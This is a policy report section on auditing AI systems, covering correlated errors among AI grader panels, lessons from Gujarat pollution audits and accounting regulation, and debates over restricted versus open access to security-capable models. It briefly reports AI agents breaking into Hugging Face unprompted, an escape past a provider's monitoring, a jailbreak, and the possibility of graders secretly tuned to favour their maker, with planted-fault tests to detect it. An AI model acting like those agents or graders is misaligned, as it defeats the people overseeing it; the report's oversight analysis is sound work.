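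Newer work estimates how many independent opinions a panel of models provides. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. The number of effectively independent votes is

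*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation. Even an unlimited number of such judges would provide only about 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independent judges would all have failed on fewer than one.

Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer to each question. These people often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel also provided only about two votes on a different task, where it was right 93% of the time.

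Other studies give a wide range of correlations:

- Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and got correlations of 0.26 or 0.35 between families, depending on the type of probe.
- *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports 0.53 between families and 0.67 within them for 17 models that process images and text.
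- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives 0.59 between different small models on estimation questions, and 0.91 between two answers from the same model.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, but an average of 0.90 among a group of other models.

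The last two studies disagree about Claude and Gemini, so an auditor can't look up one correlation for a pair of models and apply it to every task.

### What a second model adds

Suppose that two auditing models each miss 20% of faults. If a fault that one model misses is no harder than usual for the other, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

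where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation. With both rates at 20%, this becomes 0.04 + 0.16*r*. At a correlation of 0.6, both models miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6% of faults.

| Correlation | Faults both models miss | Of 20 faults the first model misses, the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | about 12 |
| 0.39 | 10.2% | about 10 |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | about 6 |
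| 0.8 | 16.8% | about 3 |

The second model still helps, but at a correlation of 0.6 it catches only about a third of what the first missed. This correlation is somewhat higher than either Kohli or Gorbett and colleagues found between model families. At Kohli's average correlation, the second model would catch about half.

Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee a large improvement. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, pairs of models from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The models' individual error rates, which varied a lot, mattered as well as the correlation between their errors.

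A less accurate model can be the better second check. Suppose an open-weight model misses 30% of faults, a hosted model misses 20%, and their misses have a correlation of only 0.3. Together they miss 11.5%, compared with 13.6% for two hosted models that each miss 20% and have a correlation of 0.6. The open-weight model would lose this advantage if its correlation with the hosted model rose above about 0.41. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that the most capable models tend to err most alike.

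### Mixed panels and human checks

Panels of judges from different model families reduce self-preference more reliably than they reduce shared errors. When Pombal and colleagues combined the votes of judges from five families, the panel was at least as accurate as its members and less biased towards their outputs, but some bias remained. They attribute the improvement mainly to including good judges, and less to the variety of families. Kohli's panel of nine was right on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for its best member. More sophisticated ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors.

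Majority voting may be the wrong way to use a panel in an audit, because an auditor can follow up on a single dissent. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 29 of those. If people had correctly settled the rest, the error rate would have fallen from 28% to 2.9%. They would have had to check 681 questions, though Kohli had deliberately included many hard ones.

People can find faults that the models all missed by spot-checking the work the models passed, but a small sample often won't include one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain a fault, about 14 of those get past both models in the example above, and neither model raises false alarms. Someone who reads 50 of the 914 transcripts that both models passed has about a 55% chance of finding a missed fault. Reading 200 raises the chance to about 97%.

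Human graders also disagree with one another. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained annotators agreed on only 66.5% of 400 comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute has published a statistical method for estimating how much scores change when a model grades instead of a person. This estimate is more informative than a count of disagreements.

Gorbett and colleagues tested an easier check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite separately. If two models each accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share an error, which is clear without doing the arithmetic. For text answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It can't expose a consistent mistake, such as when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

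They also trained a detector to pick out the agreed claims most likely to be false, which could show human checkers where to look. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of data but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new kinds. It also needs access to the models' internal activity, so an auditor could use it with open-weight models but not through an ordinary API.

Other proposed remedies have done less well:

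| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Hiding the author's name | Ansari and colleagues' judges still favoured their own answers |
| Giving the judge detailed criteria | Almost no change in Ansari and colleagues' study; bias persisted in Pombal and colleagues' study even with objective criteria |
| Making the judge reason first | Reduced bias in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, but had inconsistent effects in Roytburg and colleagues' study |

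### Calibration on known faults

Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and tested model against correct answers. An auditor could do this by planting faults in transcripts or code and counting how many each grader misses. If two graders each miss 40 of 200 planted faults, and both miss the same 27, the correlation between their misses is (0.135 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.6. The auditor would then know roughly how much the second grader adds on this kind of work.

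Pombal and colleagues used the same principle in their coding experiment, since they knew which programs failed. But they measured the judges' bias, not whether calibration improves an audit. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, which would make the graders look better than they are.

### Whether a provider could tune its model to favour itself

The experiments measured bias in models as their makers released them. They did not test whether a company had trained its model to overlook the company's own faults. Such training is not needed to explain the biases they found, which appeared in both open-weight and hosted models. Familiar wording and shared mistakes can explain much of the bias.

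A deliberate bias could be hard to recognise because ordinary self-preference varies so much. Self-preference ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places among Ansari and colleagues' eight judges, so a company could make its model somewhat more lenient and stay within that range.

Auditors could test whether an AI grader is lenient toward its own maker's models, deliberately or not, by planting the same faults in transcripts from several companies' models and checking whether the grader misses more of them in its maker's transcripts. If a provider hosts the grader, auditors would need to repeat the test during the audit, in case the provider has changed the model or treats their account differently.

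## Evidence from financial and environmental auditing

In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, false reports that factories met pollution limits fell by about 80% after three main changes: a central fund paid the auditors, factories could no longer choose them, and other experts re-checked some of their work. This is better evidence on how auditors are affected by who pays and chooses them than the studies of AI graders, which measured bias in models and did not vary who paid or chose the human auditor. Official reviews of accounting reach different conclusions about how much harm results from having a small number of large auditors. None of this evidence is closely relevant to tool dependence, because a financial auditor doesn't need a client's product to check the client's accounts.

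### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state's pollution control board. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

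The researchers and the board tested a new system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They used random selection to put 233 factories under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost and a small profit.
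- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors there that they might. Duflo and colleagues could then compare both groups' reports with independent measurements. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

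| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to the colleges | about 56% | about 62% |

Auditors overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points under the old system and by about 5 under the new one. After the reform, they still reported too many readings just below the limit, so some false reporting continued.

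Nine audit firms worked under both systems in 2009, and 15 did in 2010. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new one. The result is therefore not explained by better auditors choosing to join the new system.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report because the board threatened closure or ordered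 a power cut in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at factories under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when these payments began at the start of the second year.

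They also explain why one part might fail without the others. If nobody checked their work, auditors could collect a higher fee and still not take the measurements. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, even with re-checks. An AI company that paid into a central fund but picked its own assessor would therefore copy only part of what worked in Gujarat.

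The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Credit ratings

Many companies that issue bonds pay an agency to rate them, much as Gujarat's factories paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers plausibly had more business at stake.

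They also cite work by Griffin and Tang on one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments backed by bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these investments more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

Neither study assigned payment at random, so both are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. But Griffin and Tang's result suggests an inexpensive precaution for AI assessors, separating the staff who win contracts from those who reach conclusions.

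In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. An issuer that has already paid can't withhold the fee if it dislikes the rating, but it can still take its next bond to another agency.

### Concentration among accounting firms

A few accounting firms audit most large American public companies. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, reported in *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) that four firms audited 98% of American public companies with more than $1 billion in revenue in 2006, but only 22% of those with less than $100 million, down from 44% in 2002.

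Of the large companies GAO surveyed, 82% said they had three or fewer choices of auditor, and about 60% thought there was too little competition. A company choosing among four audit firms can have fewer than four options because independence rules restrict what else an auditor may sell to its client. If AI auditing adopted similar rules, an assessor that did consulting or research for a developer might also have to decline to audit that developer.

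GAO nevertheless found no significant harm. Using a statistical model, it attributed rising fees to factors other than concentration, and many of the people it consulted thought audit quality had improved. Some credited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a body to oversee auditors. But clients' opinions are weak evidence of quality, and GAO published its review in January 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis. Investors advising that body later called the crisis the first big test of the reforms and concluded that "they failed that test".

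Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was more critical. Its *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) found that the same four firms carried out 97% of audits of the FTSE 350, an index of large listed companies. It concluded that choice was limited and the market was not resilient. It also called companies' selection of their own auditors a deep-seated problem that audit committees, the board committees that run the selection, only partly solved. Inspections by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, had found widespread shortcomings.

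The CMA recommended closer supervision of audit committees and separation of the four firms' audit and consulting businesses. It also wanted most large companies to hire two auditors jointly, so that smaller audit firms could build capacity. The largest and most complex companies could be exempt at first, but the regulator might commission reviews of their audits while they were still under way. As with the re-checks in Gujarat, the audited company would not choose the reviewer.

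Poor audits in a concentrated market don't prove that concentration caused them. Large auditors may even do better work, though the evidence cited here doesn't measure the quality of their audits. About 90% of the large companies in GAO's survey cited lack of capacity as a reason not to use a smaller firm, and people GAO consulted warned that breaking up the big firms could lose expertise. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar advantage in product testing, where large organisations can spread the cost of laboratories and accreditation over many kinds of product. Duflo and colleagues say that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but they don't think concern for reputation is enough without regulatory oversight.

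Recent British experience suggests that smaller audit firms can win small clients more easily than they can win large ones. *Big Four's AIM exodus accelerates as mid-tier firms seize mandates* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that mid-sized firms gained clients on London's junior stock market as the four largest deliberately withdrew. Grant Thornton, a smaller rival, had retreated from large audits after being fined for shortcomings and was trying to return, according to *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation* (The Irish Times, 2026). *FRC publishes ARAQ 2026, reports audit quality improving but uneven* (Umesh, 2026) covers the regulator's latest review of the whole market.

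Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, but its size did not keep it independent of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, including consulting on work that Andersen later had to audit.

Each of the four big accounting firms audited more than a thousand public companies in 2006, so losing an ordinary client would have cost it little. An assessor that specialises in leading AI developers can't spread its risk across as many clients.

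### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Brundage and colleagues propose many safeguards for AI auditors, with very different amounts of evidence.

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Payment from a pool run by a regulator | The Gujarat experiment, though only in combination with random assignment and re-checks |
| A body that audits the auditors | The Gujarat re-checks support the principle; US inspections of financial auditors have exposed poor work, but the problems have persisted |
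| The lead auditor's signature on the findings | A study of British company audits, which Brundage and colleagues cite as showing better results |
| Limits on selling other services to the client | The Enron case, and a review of experimental and archival research that they cite |
| Public disclosure of the audit's terms | They say only that it "may improve audit quality" |
| Waiting periods before staff move between auditor and client | Standard practice in finance; they cite the US regulator's rules, not a test of the effect |
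| Payment by insurers | An argument about incentives |

Insurers could fund audits, and they should want accurate ones because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has little reason to pay someone to measure it. Customers in high-stakes industries or a levy on AI developers could also fund audits. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence on these alternatives too limited to recommend one. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on moving away from developers paying auditors directly, but Anthropic still plans to pay Accenture itself.

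### How far these cases apply to AI

The findings on how auditors are paid and chosen should apply best to AI, because an AI assessor who wants another contract has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all trained to take the same measurements, while AI assessors may specialise in different areas, such as deception or hacking. A regulator could still choose at random among the few assessors qualified for each task. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and learning an AI company's internal systems may take just as long.

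Re-checks deter an auditor less when the auditor has few clients. If an auditor falsifies ten audits and each has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that at least one gets a re-check is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

If a regulator re-checks a random 20% of audits, an assessor with ten clients has an 89% chance of having at least one audit re-checked. For an assessor with three AI companies as clients, the chance is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%, and the regulator would have to re-check at least 52% of audits to restore it to 89%. That would be a small number of re-checks because there are so few developers, but each could be expensive, and the second assessor would need the same access as the first.

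Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI system. The colleges could take a second reading with the same equipment, but two competent assessors may disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore work best on tasks with known answers, such as finding deliberately planted faults. Accurate audits might also change little if nobody acts on them, since the factories that cleaned up were mainly those facing severe penalties.

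Experience in aviation suggests that assessors who work inside a company can come under pressure from its management. Before two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing employees represented the US aviation regulator in certifying their own company's aircraft. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Assessors embedded at AI companies don't work for the company they assess, which should protect them from some of this pressure.

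These cases offer no close parallel to AI auditors' dependence on tools controlled by the companies they audit. Auditors in Gujarat didn't need a factory's permission to use their own measuring equipment. A central fund could have paid for METR's computing at OpenAI, but it could not have turned off the classifiers that blocked the work.

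## The arguments for restricted and for open access

The main argument for restricting access to the best security models is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. The benefit depends on how fast defenders can fix flaws, and Anthropic's public records show a large backlog. The argument also gives providers little reason to exclude a small number of vetted auditors. When Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in internet cryptography, outsiders could check almost none of the companies' claims about those weaknesses.

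Advocates of restricted access and of open access want much the same outcome. In August more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Hugging Face, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter urging a surge in defensive work. The two sides disagree about who should have the most capable models in the meantime.

### A head start for defenders

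Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public so that companies running critical software could repair it first. OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026. It calls the present a "defender's window", a short period when AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI wants AI companies and governments to equip defenders before offensive capability becomes widely available.

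OpenAI's *Defense Factory* gives two reasons defenders can stay ahead. They can let AI agents read their own source code, which outsiders often can't see. They can also use leading hosted models, while the attackers OpenAI has in mind use open-weight ones. A chart on the same page shows defenders staying ahead of widely available models, but OpenAI labels its curves as illustrations, not measurements or forecasts.

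Too much restriction is also easier to correct than too wide a release. A provider that starts with fifty users can admit more the next month, but it can't undo attacks that a wider release has already enabled.

One of the best replies to the case for restricted access comes from Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy. In April Baker said that malicious groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm", according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). If mid-level models are enough for many attacks, keeping the best ones from most defenders leaves those defenders exposed without stopping the attacks. But GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a test network that the leading open-weight model failed to breach, so the best models would still help an attacker with a hard target.

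Restriction also relies on the provider to judge how dangerous its model is. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, concedes that the company underestimated its models' ability to carry out real attacks until its agents broke into Hugging Face. A company that underestimates a model may restrict it too late. That risk is a reason for a cautious first release, but also for letting outsiders test the model before the company decides whether to restrict it.

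### The head-start argument in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows when restriction works. Suppose that a new model could find 5,000 flaws in widely used software. A restricted group fixes 200 of them a month and has six months before attackers get a similar tool. With wider access, defenders fix 500 a month, but attackers get the tool after three months. Restriction removes more flaws in time only if

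restricted fixing rate × restricted head start > wider fixing rate × wider head start

| Release | Flaws fixed per month | Head start | Fixed in time | Left for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 200 | 6 months | 1,200 | 3,800 |
| Wider | 500 | 3 months | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Restricted for three months, then wider | 200, then 500 | 6 months | 2,100 | 2,900 |
| Open weights at once | Any | None | 0 | 5,000 |

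In this example, defenders fix more flaws in time with wider access. They work 2.5 times as fast, so restriction would have to give them a head start more than 2.5 times as long, or over seven and a half months, to do better. A provider may not be able to provide such a long head start, because open-weight models have trailed the best hosted ones by about four to seven months in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. But small changes to the example reverse the result. If attackers got the tool after two months of wider access instead of three, defenders would fix only 1,000 flaws in time, fewer than under restriction.

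The staged release does best if attackers always need three months to exploit wider access and a comparable open-weight model arrives after six months. Restricting access beyond the third month then gains no time and means 300 fewer fixes a month. Anthropic's actual policy was roughly like this. It began with about fifty organisations in April and let individuals apply by October.

The table disadvantages open weights because it covers only the period before attackers get the tool. Defenders keep fixing flaws after that, and a supporter of open weights would say that most of the fixing happens then.

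### Who fixes the flaws

Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) analyses the November 2 version, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the full breakdown.

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings that Anthropic reports | 37,966 |
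| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed, but duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Listed, but not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers and not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings, the share is 217 of 5,276, or about 4%. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total and marked only 15 more as fixed.

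VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, concludes that the project has overwhelmed the maintainers of open-source software. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found them correct but incomplete. The 217 flaws are only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, about 12% of the 5,087 it had reported to them. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also repair their own products privately, and neither count includes those repairs.

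Maintainers may also not have had time to deal with many of the reports, because Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries after September 8.

Even the higher figure, 629 fixes over about seven months, is roughly 90 a month, far below the 200 a month in the example. At that rate, maintainers would need about four years to fix the other 4,458 flaws Anthropic had reported, and they would fix about 540 in a six-month head start. At the rate implied by the lower figure, 217, they would fix fewer than 200 in that time. The private repairs could make the true total much larger, but outsiders can't count them.

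The shortage is mostly of people to check what the models find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October and that its reviewers had checked about 6,000. Anthropic now also sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them, so their maintainers do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck describes as published, the project rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed nine. Other projects may have received better reports.

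If wider access only brought in more people to search for flaws, the fixing rate would stay at 200 a month instead of rising to 500. Three months of wider access would then remove 600 flaws, half as many as restriction. Extra reports could also slow maintainers down. Since late October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because of what Cornelißen quotes as an "avalanche" of them.

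Access might raise the rate of repair if it went to people who check and fix code. Cornelißen runs a small AI-based scanner that confirms each flaw before reporting it, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. This is a company's account of its own product, and the sample is small, but it is consistent with the curl case. The backlog is therefore a reason to give maintainers models and money, rather than a reason to restrict or open access in general.

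### What the model leaves out

Some flaws matter far more than others. VulnCheck has traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have used. A restricted group that fixed the fifty worst flaws in operating systems and browsers might do more good than a wider group that fixed 1,500 minor ones. This is the best argument for Anthropic's decision to begin with the largest software companies.

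A published fix also protects users only after they install it. Until then, a model can work out the flaw from the fix and build an attack, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. A group that publishes fixes faster than users install them could make some of those users less safe.

The model counts only flaws in ordinary software, so it assigns no value to outside checks on the providers. An auditor who shows that a company's monitoring fails may prevent another escape like the one at OpenAI without removing any of the 5,000 flaws.

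Admitting auditors would also reduce the head start only slightly, so the head-start argument is a reason to vet them but a weak reason to exclude them. Suppose 20 audit organisations joined a programme with 200 members, and all 220 were equally likely to leak or misuse the model. The risk would rise by about 10%. Good vetting could make the increase smaller, and the original 200 members would keep fixing flaws at the same rate.

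### Wide hosted access with monitoring

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, wants providers to offer their strongest security models widely, watch for abuse and respond quickly. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders would gain more than attackers for several reasons:

- There are far more defenders, and they have more computing power.
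- Defenders control the software and can check it before release.
- Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, so a better model adds little for them.
- Attackers are unlikely to rely on a hosted model when its provider can watch and block them, and they can use open-weight models that are only a few months behind.

In the head-start model's terms, Saxe expects wider access to raise the fixing rate a lot and shorten the head start only a little. Saxe points out that AI has been good at writing deceptive messages for years without transforming crime, and cites threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft in which AI mostly improves existing methods.

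The most serious objection is that monitoring works only if the provider can tell an attacker from a defender. Both may ask a model to read some code and find its flaws. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak that prompted the US government's June order consisted of little more than such a request. Unskilled attackers also have much more to gain from a capable model, which complicates Saxe's point about skilled ones. Saxe was writing on July 1, days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident doesn't refute Saxe's reading of the crime reports, because no human attacker directed the agents, but it showed that models could now carry out such an attack themselves.

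Under Saxe's policy, an auditor could start work without applying for access, but the provider would still see the auditor's prompts and could still close the account. This matters a great deal when the auditor is examining the provider or one of its rivals, though little when it is testing a bank's network.

### Open weights

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), published two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, makes the fullest case for openness among these positions. It divides security work into finding a flaw, confirming it, coordinating the response and spreading the fix. Many people can do each of these jobs in an open project, while a closed project leaves them all to one vendor, making that vendor "a single point of failure".

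That phrase refers to closed software, but a similar argument applies to hosted models. When Anthropic switched off two models in June, every customer lost access to them at once, which could not have happened with downloaded copies.

Hugging Face also argues that open models give defenders the same class of tools that attackers can get, and that an organisation can run them privately and inspect how its own monitoring works. It adds that Mythos succeeded because of a whole system, including computing power and the software around the model, so experts could get similar results from smaller models. Schneier on Security offers some support for this, reporting that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. But a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced where it is.

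Open access has drawbacks that no provider can reverse. *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, points out that a developer can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, and that users can remove the safeguards. Permanent copies allow an auditor to repeat a test years later, but they also allow a criminal to keep the model for good.

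Many of the best open-weight models are also Chinese. This alarms Saxe, who imagines models under Beijing's indirect control doing 80% of the AI work in democracies, including running commands on live servers. Saxe therefore wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, but concedes that these would help attackers too. The 80% figure is hypothetical, and the claim that Chinese influence is the greater risk is only Saxe's judgement.

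An auditor can limit this risk by running a Chinese model on an isolated machine, where it can't send data out, but isolation doesn't reveal whether the model has a hidden bias. OpenMined cites an analysis from Stanford HAI and DigiChina which found that users can often remove Chinese censorship fairly easily, but that deeper preferences may remain. An auditor could check for bias more directly by planting known faults and counting how many the model misses.

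The supply of new models is also uncertain. OpenMined cites reports that the US government is considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models and that the Chinese government may limit foreign access to the country's most capable systems. Auditors could keep the copies they have, but those would fall behind newer models.

Open-weight models can investigate real incidents, which supports Hugging Face's position. But they failed on the hardest test network, and nobody can recall them once they are released. Both facts support restricting the most capable models. An auditor could act on both arguments by keeping a downloaded model for confidential work and applying for access to a hosted one for hard targets.

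### Restriction and power

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that restriction gives a few companies and US agencies too much control. It grants that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, but warns about the precedent, because a less scrupulous company could later use safety as a reason to decide who gets AI and what answers they receive.

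Its most revealing example for auditors is Claude Fable 5. Anthropic told users when Fable's safeguards passed a request to the weaker Opus 4.8, except when it suspected distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Researchers objected, and on June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too.

An auditor may send thousands of systematic questions, which could look like distillation. If the provider silently switched the auditor from Fable to Opus 4.8, the auditor might publish Opus's results as Fable's, or search for flaws with Opus, find none, and wrongly attribute that result to Fable. An ordinary refusal is much less harmful because the auditor knows about it. The episode strongly supports a duty to disclose such switches, but it supports open weights less strongly, since disclosure would solve the problem.

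Governments gain power from restriction too. In June the White House ordered federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codemaking and codebreaking agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

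An independent audit has to produce conclusions that others can rely on. A secret review by the NSA doesn't give customers, insurers or other governments such conclusions, though the agency's checks may be excellent and few outside bodies have its expertise.

The Stimson Center also claims that restriction diverts money and attention from making software more resilient. The evidence for this is weaker. The Center cites a proposed $700 million cut to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, but doesn't show that restrictions on AI caused it. A government can restrict models and pay for software repairs at the same time, and OpenAI's proposals include more investment in defence.

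### Limited release with mandatory disclosure

Schneier on Security accepts part of Anthropic's case, calling it "sensible" to give the largest vendors early access so they could patch first. But fifty companies can't replace the expertise of the whole research community. Models do best on the kind of code they saw most in training, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. They may do worse on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software, where an attacker who knows the field could make up for the model's weakness. That is a good reason to give funded access to academics and specialists in those fields.

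The essay also proposes mandatory publication of overall performance figures, especially false-alarm rates. In April Anthropic reported that its model and security contractors agreed 89% of the time on how severe flaws were, but it did not give a false-alarm rate for the model's unfiltered output.

Anthropic has since published more, though voluntarily and using its own definitions. Its dashboard shows that 94.2% of checked findings were real. Cornelißen explains that outside security firms checked 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total, and that those counted as real include duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Cornelißen also reports an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

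These gaps are an argument for mandatory disclosure with fixed definitions. Outsiders could estimate the false-alarm rate to within about five percentage points by reviewing a random 400 of the 37,966 findings. This would address two objections a provider might raise, that it can't publish a rate for findings nobody has checked and that checkers are scarce.

Funded access is harder to make independent of the provider. A provider can withdraw the credits it gives researchers, and even a researcher with public money would need the provider's permission to use a restricted model, unless the law required the provider to grant access.

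### Verified claims about who is asking

OpenMined proposes a middle way between provider and user control. In its view, the models that refused to help Hugging Face could have done the work, but their provider couldn't check who was asking. It wants users to be able to attach verifiable claims to a request. With such claims, Hugging Face could have proved its identity, shown that the logs came from its own machines, and stated that it was investigating a break-in. The provider could then have made a narrow exception for that job.

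Current access programmes check a person or organisation in advance and approve a category of work. OpenMined's claims would also cover the particular request, which might justify exceptions that a provider would never give a user permanently. These claims would be more trustworthy than a statement of authorisation in the prompt, which an attacker could also write.

A verified claim can still be misleading, because an intruder who has taken over a company's server can send genuine logs from it. The provider would therefore have to verify the user as well. OpenMined is also promoting its own framework, which it is still testing, and its article doesn't report a trial in which a provider accepted such claims.

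The proposal would only partly help an auditor. The audited company could sign a statement that the auditor has permission to test a certain network, and a rival's model could accept it, but the rival would then learn who was under audit. A certificate confirming the auditor's accreditation and authority without naming the client would avoid this. In either case the provider would still decide whether to give permission, so OpenMined's method makes permission easier to justify but doesn't give the auditor a right to it.

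### The unpublished cryptographic findings

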